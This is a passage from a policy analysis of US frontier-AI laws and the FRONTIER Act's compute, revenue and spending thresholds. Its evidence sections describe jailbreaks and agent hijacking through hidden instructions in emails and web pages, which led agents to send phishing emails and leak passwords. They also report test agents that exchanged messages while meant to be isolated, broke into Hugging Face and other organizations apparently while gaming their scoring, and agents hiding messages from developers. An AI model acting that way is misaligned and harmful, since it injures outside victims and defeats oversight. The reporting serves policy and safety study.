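The modifier probably has no obligations either, at least in California and New York, where the definitions depend on the modifier's own compute. A reader of the newsletter questioned this, pointing out that the compute count includes the original training run. Illinois is harder to predict. Its definition covers a person who "trains" a frontier model using enough compute to meet the threshold, and doesn't specify whose compute counts. A company that retrained someone else's 10^26 model in Illinois could therefore be a frontier developer there. But the compute count refers to modifications that "the developer" applies to an earlier model, which may suggest that a single developer must do both the original training and the modifications.

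Hosts are companies that run a model on their own computers and sell access to it. A host that has trained nothing above the compute threshold has no duties under these laws, even if it serves millions of people. A frontier developer that hosts models may have to report on other companies' models, because the laws require it to publish a transparency report before "deploying a new frontier model" and don't specify that the model must be its own. If Google has trained a model above 10^26 operations, for example, this wording could require it to report on another company's frontier model before offering it through its cloud service. Legislators probably did not intend this, and the report's required contents, such as "the internet website of the frontier developer", fit a developer's own model better.

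None of the three laws determines who pays for harm. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 53 does not impose downstream liability on developers. The New York State Senate's text lets a large developer argue that another person caused the harm, which would be a natural defense if someone else had altered its model. Injured people would have to rely on ordinary negligence or product-liability law, and would find it as hard as a state would to sue a company abroad.

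### Remedies for developers out of reach

A legislature could start by requiring foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States who can accept service of a lawsuit. In their New York and Illinois filings, developers must name three contacts to answer official inquiries, but the acts do not authorize those contacts to accept service. An agent would make it simple to serve a foreign developer but would not help collect a penalty, and a developer determined to ignore the state would not appoint one.

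**Duties on hosts** would reach companies that states can already sue. A law could require any company that sells access to a powerful open model to test it, watch for misuse and report incidents, whoever trained it. This would cover a Chinese model on an American cloud service, which is how many businesses would prefer to use one. Hosts can also see what users do. But a host would be paying to test a model it did not build, and small hosts might stop offering open models. The law would not cover people who run copies on their own machines. It would also need a trigger other than 10^26 operations, or it would exempt the Chinese models that people use now.

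Cloud providers could also watch for large training runs. But in *Regulating AI Development*, Koonin (2026), a physicist at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former US under secretary for science, argues that outsiders cannot tell a rented cluster training a 70-billion-parameter model from one forecasting the weather. That may be true of a model of that size. A run of 10^26 operations is easier to notice, because renting 10,000 chips for the roughly 116 days needed would cost about $111 million at $4 per chip-hour. The provider would know which customer paid, though not necessarily what the customer was computing. Developers that own their chips or rent from providers outside the United States would escape this check.

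**Procurement bans** avoid jurisdiction problems because a government can choose what it buys. Texas and New York barred DeepSeek's app from state devices in early 2025. A ban protects government data and denies the developer some sales, but it does not make the developer assess its model's risks. A state could encourage such assessments by buying only from developers that publish a framework, wherever they are based.

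**Restricting market access** puts more pressure on a developer. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it, and the authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app disappeared from Italian app stores. A US state might try something similar, but barring a foreign product from its market would invite a constitutional challenge. The federal government has firmer powers. In 2024 the Commerce Department banned sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky on national-security grounds. Even a federal ban on a developer's app and paid service would leave downloaded copies of its model in use.

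China may itself limit foreign access to its models. Its 2023 rules on generative AI apply to services offered to the Chinese public, and services that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment before launch. Hogue-Spears argues that regulators could extend this assessment to dangerous capabilities without a new legal theory. He also reports that China's Commerce Ministry held talks in mid-2026 with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai on limiting foreign access to their strongest models, including those still in development. Such limits could stop new open-weight releases. But open weights are China's most successful way of spreading its AI abroad, and Hogue-Spears expects restricting them to be Beijing's hardest decision.

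An international agreement could bind developers that no American court can reach. Koonin thinks a comprehensive treaty would fail because inspectors could not verify it and countries would abandon it when it became a burden. He prefers narrow agreements on uses such as designing biological weapons or attacking nuclear command systems, and offers international screening of DNA orders as a model. These agreements would restrict how people use AI, but would not necessarily require DeepSeek to assess a model before publishing it, which is the duty that matters most for open weights. An agreement on testing before release would address that duty more directly, and countries could partly verify compliance by testing the published weights themselves.

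### Would strict rules push users to foreign models?

Rules that a state can enforce only against domestic developers may raise those developers' costs and send customers to foreign competitors that ignore the rules. Koonin makes a broad version of this objection, arguing that regulation that slows only Western developers "is not a safety policy" and that a lab unhappy with domestic supervision could move abroad or publish its weights.

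Moving abroad would not by itself exempt a lab from these laws. New York's test depends on where a model is developed, deployed or operating, so a lab that moved to Singapore and kept its New York customers would still be covered. The move would make the lab harder to sue, but it would also put its access to American customers at risk.

There is good evidence that many customers use Chinese models. From September 21 to 27, 2026, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash was the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. It handled 19.6 trillion tokens and ranked first for the second week running. Global Times' *What does DeepSeek's doubling annualized revenue mean for China’s AI commercialization?* gives these figures. The newspaper is state-run and has an interest in the story, but it attributes the data to OpenRouter. OpenRouter's users are mostly software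 developers, many of whom care about price, so they do not represent the whole market.

Price explains this better than regulation does. The Decoder reported that V4-Pro was roughly 11 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for input and 35 times cheaper for output. Complying with current laws costs very little by comparison. If Anthropic spent $10 million a year on compliance, that would be about 0.015 percent of its $65 billion in annualized revenue in mid-2026. A price increase of that size would not change anyone's choice of model.

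Koonin would require labs operating in the United States to keep detailed records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents and to give a government body confidential access. The state laws already require something close to this from large developers, so his objection applies mainly to stricter rules, such as approval before release.

Foreign open-weight models would be a stronger objection to the emergency-shutdown power that California's advisers have proposed. Business software stopped working overnight when Anthropic suspended its models in June, and Hogue-Spears advises companies to keep a second provider ready. Some companies would choose a Chinese open-weight model they can run themselves. A state order to shut down an American model would then move their work to one the state could not shut down.

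## How much danger has come from developers outside the thresholds?

Government testers have found that some models from exempt developers help with malicious requests far more readily than American models do. Yet the most serious AI security breaches that companies disclosed in 2026 involved OpenAI and Anthropic, which both earn many times the $500 million revenue threshold. Nearly all the evidence about exempt developers concerns Chinese companies whose models take too little compute to be covered. Almost no evidence concerns labs that only the revenue test would exempt, because those labs have released little that outsiders can test.

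### What did government testers find?

In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing center, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, the testers ran the weights themselves instead of using DeepSeek's online service. The results therefore don't reflect any filters the company may add for its customers.

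In one test, which used a common jailbreak (a prompt worded to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse), R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Another test measured agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent reads while doing a task. Agents running on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely to follow the hidden instructions than agents running on the American models. In the simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on their users' passwords.

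The US government had a political interest in this result. The evaluation carried out part of President Trump's AI Action Plan, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used it to argue that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". But researchers at Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had found much the same eight months earlier. As Fortune (2025) reported, they tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on the original R1, and it blocked none. If those prompts are a fair sample, the model's true refusal rate was probably below 6 percent. Other leading models showed at least partial resistance.

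A model's willingness to help matters only as far as its help is useful. CAISI later reported that R1-0528 solved 35.5 percent of the security challenges in Cybench, while GPT-5 solved 73.5 percent. As a rough illustration, a jailbroken request would get working help from R1-0528 about a third of the time (0.94 × 0.355) and from an American model with GPT-5's skill about 6 percent of the time (0.08 × 0.735). This estimate combines tests that used different requests, and it assumes that the attacker asks only once. If each attempt had an independent 8 percent chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who tried 20 times would have an 81 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.92^20). Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses once will often refuse again. Still, weak safeguards probably matter most for casual misuse, because a persistent attacker has more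 reason to want the stronger model.

Nine months later, CAISI got better results from another exempt developer. Z.ai had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The testers tried 31 publicly known hijacking attacks on GLM-5.2, and none worked. When they used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones.

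GLM-5.2's resistance to misuse was uneven. The testers sent it 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks, and it refused most of them even with the best of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused during ten tasks that involved building attacks on known browser flaws, over as many as 300 messages. An attacker could therefore get its help by not mentioning the malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often and in more detail than the American models.

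The test conditions favored the American models, which ran with their developers' usual filters. GLM-5.2 ran without any, as it would for a person using a private copy. A company that hosts GLM-5.2 for others could add filters, but anyone with the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing, so CAISI treats its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 is a stronger model with fewer restraints. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that its safeguards never stopped it from attempting an attack. Because K3 completed the simulated network attack once in ten attempts, the assessment concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended business systems by itself if someone directs it and gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders, and K3 was not penalized for setting off alarms. Ten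 attempts is also a small sample, and one success is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent. The most capable closed models completed the attack in six or seven of ten attempts.

The institutes published this on July 23, 2026, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. So officials knew what the model could do before anyone could download it, but the state laws gave them no way to ask Moonshot for its own assessment.

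In September Mindgard, a company that tests AI security, announced that it had jailbroken K3 Swarm and the older Kimi K2.6. Mint's *China's Kimi AI models bypass guardrails on bioweapons, assassinations* reports that the models then discussed bioweapons and assassinations and offered ideas of their own. Mindgard did not establish whether the information would work, so the tests show that the safeguards failed but not how much harm could result.

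CAISI has not measured safeguards in every evaluation. Its report on Kimi K2 Thinking covered abilities, censorship and downloads, and CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek's V4 Pro mainly for ability and cost. Neither gives a jailbreak or hijacking rate that can be compared with the 2025 figures.

### Do exempt developers look for danger themselves?

CAISI noted that Z.ai published no results on GLM-5.2's cyber skills, resistance to hijacking or safeguards, although Z.ai did publish coding scores. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine companies, which seven outside experts graded on 37 indicators. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI. The table adds each company's likely position under the state laws in 2026.

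| Company | Likely position | Overall score (top grade 4.3) | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Large tier | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | Large tier | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Large tier | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | Large tier | 1.32 | D+ | C- | D- |
| xAI | Large tier | 0.65 | D- | D | F |
| Z.ai | Exempt: low compute and revenue | 0.88 | F | D- | C- |
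| Alibaba Cloud | Exempt: low compute | 0.87 | F | D- | C- |
| DeepSeek | Exempt: low compute and revenue | 0.47 | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | Exempt: low revenue; compute unpublished | 0.33 | F | F | F |

The average overall score is about 1.8 for the five presumed large developers and 0.6 for the four exempt ones. The groups differ most in risk assessment, which covers testing for dangerous abilities and letting outsiders check the results. All four exempt companies failed that category, and none of the large ones did. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had no published safety framework, and the reviewers urged Mistral to publish a full one. At the Seoul summit two years earlier, Z.ai and Mistral had both promised to publish frameworks.

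These grades partly measure how much a company discloses. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the institute's survey, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), and they have the four lowest scores. Answering the survey is one of the 37 indicators, as is endorsing a 2025 public statement on superintelligence. A company that tested carefully but published nothing would score badly. Mistral told the AFP news agency that the index does not suit its approach to building models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

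Non-exempt companies also refuse to answer questionnaires. The 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* had to collect information by hand on six companies that submitted no report, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, but also xAI and Anthropic.

xAI is a warning against crediting the laws for the difference. It scored lower than Z.ai and Alibaba, and it fell from fourth place to seventh in the first half of 2026, when California's law was already in force. It has published a framework, but the reviewers found no procedure that links its danger thresholds to decisions about releasing a model. The three best-graded companies had published frameworks before any state required them. Size may explain part of their lead, since a large company can pay for a safety team, and the founders' views may explain more.

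Exempt developers sometimes test their models for danger. In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had removed cyber-related material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing its weights. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0 percent, against 90.5 percent for a similar version trained without the precautions, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model still outperformed its predecessor. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the scores, and no US state law required the company to run the test or publish the result.

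### Where did the 2026 incidents happen?

The most serious breach began in an OpenAI cybersecurity test. Between July 11 and 13, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' records and reported in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had shared more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to learn how the test scored them.

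On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April. One of the models published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Anthropic disclosed a fourth hacking incident in September. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI paused training of its latest models that month after agents had probed US government websites.

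The public evidence about danger from Google and Meta is of other kinds. The Future of Life Institute notes that people have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that their chatbots encouraged users who later killed themselves. Meta said in September that it had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, which is a precaution rather than an incident.

All four companies are well above the revenue threshold and had probably crossed the compute threshold by 2026. If so, California's full requirements applied to them when the breaches happened. Those requirements did not prevent the breaches, which is unsurprising because the law mandates disclosure and sets no technical standards.

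It also isn't clear that the law prompted the disclosures. In the Hugging Face case, the victim disclosed the attack first. Nobody died in these attacks, so most of the definition of a critical safety incident would not apply. An agent that hides messages from its developer might meet the part about deception, if doing so materially raised catastrophic risk. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic filed one.

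There is also reason to think the pattern is real and not only a product of disclosure. Breaking into a company takes skill, and the large developers have the most skilled models. The Future of Life Institute describes how Anthropic's Mythos found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, for as little as $50 per run. In its browser tests, Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target. A weaker model that tried to escape a test might fail. On this view, the exempt developers have caused less trouble because their models can do less, and this protection will last only as long as that remains true.

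### Why silence from exempt developers proves little

If exempt developers had ten comparable breaches in 2026, and each had a 10 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that outsiders would hear of none would be 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. If each had a 50 percent chance, it would be about 0.1 percent. The absence of reported breaches is therefore strong evidence of safety only if most breaches become public, and nobody has measured how often they do at exempt developers.

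An incident is almost certainly more likely to become public if it happens at a large company. METR and other outside groups investigated the Hugging Face attack, and journalists follow every new model from these companies. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to trusted partners so that the government could assess the model (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #77*). It had restricted Anthropic's strongest models in June. Even under this scrutiny, Anthropic's breaches took up to three months to become public.

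OpenAI regularly publishes reports on malicious users it has blocked, and Mint notes that Anthropic recently stopped attempts to use one of its models for work that could support biological weapons. Both companies could detect this misuse because the requests ran on their own computers, whereas Moonshot cannot monitor downloaded copies of Kimi. If most recorded misuse comes from the large companies' own monitoring, the record will make those companies look like the main source of danger.

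The large developers also run many more agents than a lab with a hundredth of their revenue, so they would have more accidents even if their agents were just as safe. A fair comparison would need incidents per million agent-hours, but no company publishes its agent-hours.

### What the missing duties would have shown

Several of the duties that exempt developers escape exist to produce information. The table sets them against what is publicly known.

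| Duty | What it would have shown about an exempt developer | What outsiders know instead |
|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | How dangerous a model must be before the company holds it back | DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had none by June 2026 |
| Risk summary with each release | Results of tests for weapons and hacking ability | None from Z.ai on GLM-5.2's cyber ability; one set of scores that Moonshot chose to publish |
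| Regular summaries to the state on internal use | Whether a model has slipped past its overseers inside the lab | Nothing for a lab that keeps its models private |
| Critical safety incident report | Severe harm, or a model that deceives its developer | No reports required below 10^26 operations |

The third row is the most serious gap for labs without products. The breaches at OpenAI and Anthropic all occurred before or outside ordinary commercial use, in the companies' own tests. A lab with no customers can run the same kind of test, and no state requires it to explain how it manages the risks. As a result, the public cannot tell whether the best-funded private labs have had no such incidents, have failed to notice them, or have kept them quiet.

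These duties alone would not have settled much. The Future of Life Institute found that the large companies' frameworks sometimes lack measurable thresholds and independent audits. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause when a model becomes too dangerous. But even a poor framework contains promises that a regulator can check, and DeepSeek had not published a framework.

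### What would change the balance?

A confirmed attack would be strong evidence for extending the laws if investigators recovered an exempt developer's model from the attacker's computer and showed that the attacker could not have done the same work without it. Finding the model alone would not be enough, since a criminal who used DeepSeek to tidy up a phishing email could have used many other tools. The case would be even stronger if the large developers' models had refused the same requests.

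Researchers could answer part of the question without waiting for an attack by running a controlled trial. Mindgard's jailbreaks and CAISI's biology tests measured whether a model would answer, but not whether its answers would help an attacker. A trial could give some volunteers a jailbroken open-weight model and others only a search engine, then compare how far each group gets on a safe substitute for a dangerous task. A large difference would show that exempt developers already publish something harmful, while no difference would suggest that their weak safeguards matter little for now.

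CAISI could also run its 2025 jailbreak and hijacking tests on every major new model and publish the rates. If exempt developers kept improving as Z.ai did, the objection to the thresholds would weaken. If an open-weight model with K3's level of restraint completed the simulated network attack in six or seven of ten attempts, anyone who downloaded it would have roughly the attack capability that only the strongest closed models offered in mid-2026.

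None of these measurements would cover a lab that releases nothing. The best source on such labs may be California's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish an anonymized summary of critical safety incidents each year from January 2027. If the office separately counted reports from frontier developers with revenue below $500 million, even one case of a model evading its developer's monitoring would be direct evidence that the revenue test had exempted a lab with a dangerous model. A count of zero would be harder to interpret, because no state can fine those labs for failing to report.

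## Would a spending test catch labs that earn little?

A spending test counts what a company pays to develop AI, so a lab can meet it with investors' money before it has any customers. If a law imposes its heavier duties on labs that meet either a spending test or a revenue test, a lab with no sales owes those duties once it spends enough. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal proposal, applies them only to labs that meet both, so a lab with no sales stays in the Act's lightest tier however much it spends.

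### The case for covering companies

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that AI safety duties should depend on the size of the developer, not the properties of a model. They point out that some dangers do not come from any model. A company might let a foreign government steal a powerful training method, hire a saboteur, or quietly abolish an internal safeguard. Other dangers come from models working together. A capable AI agent that knows nothing about biological weapons, paired with a weaker model that knows about them, could be more dangerous than either alone.

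Regulators approve drugs one at a time because what a drug maker does after release usually doesn't make the drug riskier. They supervise banks as institutions because a failure inside a bank can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. AI developers have been compared to banks because they keep changing their products after release, and a flaw in one system can spread to others that the developer builds or runs.

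Ball and Ramakrishnan also give practical reasons. The leading companies change more slowly than their models do, so legislators would need to update the law less often. A high spending threshold would spare startups and let the government concentrate its few experts on a handful of firms.

Their sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to spend that much in the current one. It mentions neither revenue nor training compute. They offer the figure only as an illustration and allow other designs. A law could count only spending on compute, for example, or require a developer to pass both a compute test and a spending test.

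Counting a company's total spending also avoids the problem that Appenzeller and Perault raised about startups that refine another company's model. Each company counts only its own spending, so nobody has to decide which company's costs count toward the model.

Anthropic's operations cost about $3.4 billion in 2024. If a third of that went to AI development, its plans for the year would have brought it under the sample trigger on January 1, 2024, two years before California's revenue test would have covered it. Reflection's reported payments to SpaceX for computing power, about $1.8 billion a year, would also be enough if it used most of that computing power for development.

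The spending trigger would also cover some companies that the compute test exempts. In February 2025 Alibaba said it would invest at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, in cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. If 6 percent of that went to developing models, Alibaba would spend more than $1 billion a year on development, although Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used to train Qwen3-Max is well below the compute threshold.

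### How Congress added spending to revenue

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. Its heaviest duties applied to developers that built the most powerful models and had more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Those duties included a review by licensed independent auditors every six months. The draft's transparency and audit sections borrowed heavily from the state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), which probably explains the $500 million threshold.

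The sponsors then split the draft into separate bills. The frontier safety bill, introduced on July 23 as H.R. 9925, replaced the single revenue threshold with a basic tier and two higher tiers based on size. The table is based on the text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Every tier requires a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the dollar figures cover the preceding 36 months and include affiliates.

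| Tier | Size test | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Report on each released model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Published safety framework; yearly audit of compliance with it; registration; regular summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Licensed verifier judges whether the developer's safety practices are adequate, at least every six months |

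The revenue figure for the large tier averages $16.7 million a year, a thirtieth of the state threshold. The figure for the very large tier averages about $1.7 billion a year, more than three times the threshold.

Three hypothetical developers, each with a model above the compute threshold, show how the July bill changed the June draft:

- A lab with $30 million in yearly revenue and $2 billion in development spending over three years would have been in the lighter tier in June. In July it becomes a large developer.
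- A lab with $600 million in yearly revenue and the same spending would have needed a licensed verifier in June. In July it needs only the yearly compliance audit.
- A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that spent $700 million on development over three years would have owed the full duties in June. In July it owes only the basic ones.

Adding a spending test can open a new gap, as the third company shows. Under the chip-rental assumptions used earlier, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $111 million. If that is only a tenth of the full cost, as Appenzeller and Perault's estimate would allow, a developer that did all its own research would spend about $1.1 billion and just meet the spending threshold. A developer that saved money by copying others could stay below it. Z.ai might be in that position if it trained a model above the compute threshold, since it will probably earn more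 than $700 million in 2026.

The sponsors have given only general reasons for the new tiers. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes them as "keyed to AI-related development expenditures" but does not explain why the bill keeps a revenue condition or how the sponsors chose the figures. Obernolte said the bill concentrates on the largest developers, and his cosponsor Scott Franklin said not every developer should face the same rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Those aims explain why the bill has tiers, but not why a lab that spends $10 billion must also meet a revenue condition to count as one of the largest.

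Another federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), combines the two conditions in a similar way. It would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a dangerous system, but only if the computing used to train the system cost more than $100 million and the operator earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Its sponsors introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach, which involved an unreleased model. The bill would not cover a model like that one, because an unreleased model earns no revenue.

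### What would a lab with no sales owe?

Daniel King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation who strongly supports the FRONTIER Act, calls the double condition a loophole. He notes that a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning any revenue and still not count as very large. The large tier has the same problem because it also requires developers to meet both conditions.

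The gap is narrower than under the state laws. A lab needs only about $1.4 million a month in sales to pass $50 million in three years, and a service such as Thinking Machines' Tinker might earn that. The delay is also shorter, because the bill applies its test on the first day of every month. After the act's first year, a lab that began selling in July and took in more than $50 million that month could become a large developer on August 1, rather than in January as under the state laws, and would have 90 days to publish a framework.

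The bill does not define gross revenues, so even interest could count. A lab with $3 billion in the bank at 4 percent earns $120 million a year in interest, enough to reach $50 million in five months. Under ordinary accounting, companies other than lenders usually report interest separately from revenue, so it probably would not count. But federal tax rules generally include interest in gross receipts, and a regulator could argue for the same reading here.

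A lab that did stay below $50 million would face stricter rules under the federal bill than under the state laws. The bill sets fines of up to $1 million per violation for frontier developers of every size, and each day counts as a new violation. It also defines critical safety incidents more broadly, so a lab would have to report the theft of its model's weights or the loss of control of a model even if nobody was hurt.

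The Secretary of Commerce could also order any frontier developer to stop building or internally using a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but might not learn of the risk in time. Only large developers must send the government regular summaries of risks from internal use, and a lab that releases nothing does not publish model reports. The Secretary would depend on the lab's own incident reports or on tips, which the bill lets the public submit confidentially.

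### Either test, or spending alone?

King proposes that a developer should count as very large if it passes either the revenue or the spending threshold. This would cover the lab that has spent $12 billion and sold nothing. But because revenue is counted across the whole corporate group, it would also cover a retailer with $50 billion in sales that trained one large model for $300 million. The retailer would need a licensed verifier, while a specialist lab that had spent $9 billion on AI and earned $4 billion would not.

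Dropping the revenue condition and keeping the spending one would avoid this result. The lab with $12 billion in spending would be very large, the specialist lab would be large, and the retailer would owe the basic duties. A rich company that develops a strong model cheaply would get less oversight, but the current bill treats it the same way.

The revenue condition adds little protection for small companies, because the bill already exempts developers that have spent less than $1 billion. A lab that has spent that much can pay for a safety framework and a yearly audit even if it has no customers. The revenue condition may be meant to spare nonprofit or publicly funded laboratories, but lawmakers could exempt those directly.

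A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would administer the act and review the thresholds at least every two years, setting them to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. But the bill lets the Under Secretary only "increase" them. If a lab with no sales appeared dangerous, the Under Secretary could not lower or waive the $50 million figure, and raising it would exempt more labs. The same limit applies to the compute threshold. King wants officials to be able to raise or lower that threshold, because better algorithms may let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations.

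States might be unable to fill the gap either. As introduced, the bill would bar them from imposing new obligations on developers about transparency on catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. It would probably stop a state from extending its safety framework rules to labs with high spending and no sales.

### Where the FRONTIER Act stood in December 2026

The bill was still a proposal. In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). By December 1, Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report cited in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her version would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also add disclosure and audit duties for recursive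 self-improvement.

Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan released a summary of the new version on November 19 but no bill text. Neither account mentions a change to the revenue and spending thresholds. If the new audit duties applied only to developers that met both thresholds, they would not cover a lab with no sales.

Any bill that Congress does not pass before the new Congress convenes in January lapses, and its supporters must reintroduce it. Democrats will then control the House, and Frank Pallone is in line to chair the committee that handles the bill (Keith, 2026, *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections*). Both parties support some rules for frontier developers, but the law firm Crowell & Moring warns in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) that divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. Reintroducing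 the bill would give its sponsors a chance to change "both" to "either".

### Can a regulator measure spending?

The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred" for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, regardless of how a company accounts for them. This includes the experiments and failed attempts that DeepSeek's $6 million figure left out, but the definition leaves open several questions about what to count.

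The price of rented computing varies. Using 10,000 chips for three years takes about 263 million chip-hours, which at $4 per chip-hour costs $1.05 billion and passes the test for the large tier. At $2, which an investor that owns a cloud service might offer, the same use costs $526 million and does not pass. A lab that bought the chips for $40,000 each would pay $400 million, plus the cost of power and buildings. The purchase would stop counting after 36 months, even if the chips were still running.

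The Kill Switch Act handles this better by valuing the computing at US cloud prices, whatever the company paid. But a fixed dollar amount buys more computing as chips improve. At $4 an hour and 10^15 useful operations a second, $100 million buys about 9 × 10^25 operations, close to the state compute threshold. If the price halved, the same sum would buy 1.8 × 10^26. Over time, a spending threshold therefore exempts larger training runs unless it is adjusted, while a fixed compute threshold covers more developers.

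Another difficulty is that a lab with little revenue may pay its researchers mostly in shares. If 50 researchers each received shares that investors would value at $8 million a year, the total over three years would be $1.2 billion. If an appraiser valued the same shares at 40 percent of the investors' price, the total would be $480 million. The bill does not specify whether shares count as an amount paid or incurred, or how to value them.

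Shared costs arise when a company uses the same chips to train models and serve customers, or when a parent company's engineers also work on other products. Someone has to decide how much of these costs to count as development. The decision rarely matters for Google or Alibaba, which would be far above the threshold almost however the costs were divided, but it could matter for a mid-sized company. Costs are easiest to divide for a lab with no product, since nearly everything it spends goes to research.

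Companies might also split their spending among several legal entities so that none passes the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already handle such schemes. Courts can disregard a company that exists only on paper, bankruptcy judges can pool the debts of related firms, and labor law can treat closely linked businesses as one employer. They add that so few companies can credibly claim to be at the frontier that an attempt to evade the threshold would be obvious.

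This is a good answer to sham companies with a common owner, and the FRONTIER Act's affiliate rule has the same aim. But the rule's wording needs fixing. It defines affiliates by control "through an intermediary" and omits the state laws' reference to direct control, so read literally, it would exclude a parent that owns a lab directly. This is probably a drafting error. Neither the affiliate rule nor the court doctrines would easily cover five independent companies that each spent $300 million on a shared model.

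Outsiders would find spending figures hard to check. Private companies seldom publish accounts, and the bill's registration form asks for a developer's names, addresses, owners and contacts but not its revenue or spending. Only companies that consider themselves large would register. Revenue is also hard to check, as the long wait for Anthropic's accounts showed.

Spending does leave more evidence. A lab without customers cannot spend more than it has raised or borrowed, and American companies that sell shares privately usually have to file a notice of the amount with federal securities regulators. Cloud providers also keep invoices, so a regulator with the power to request records could compare a lab's figures with those of its suppliers. Planned spending, which Ball and Ramakrishnan's trigger includes, is harder to check because a regulator would need to see internal budgets, which companies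 can revise.

### Lean developers stay below the threshold

A $1 billion spending test does little to cover developers that reach strong capability cheaply. Under the rental assumptions above, pre-training DeepSeek's V4-Pro would have cost about $11 million. If that was a tenth of the full cost, the model cost about $110 million, far below $1 billion. DeepSeek also trains other models and has been raising $7.5 billion, so it may eventually spend more than $1 billion a year. Even then, the FRONTIER Act would not cover it until it trained a model above the compute threshold.

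Lowering the spending threshold to $100 million a year would cover more of these companies, but also many startups. Many neolabs could spend that much without training anything close to the frontier. Lawmakers could keep a compute test to screen them out, but that test would exempt DeepSeek again.

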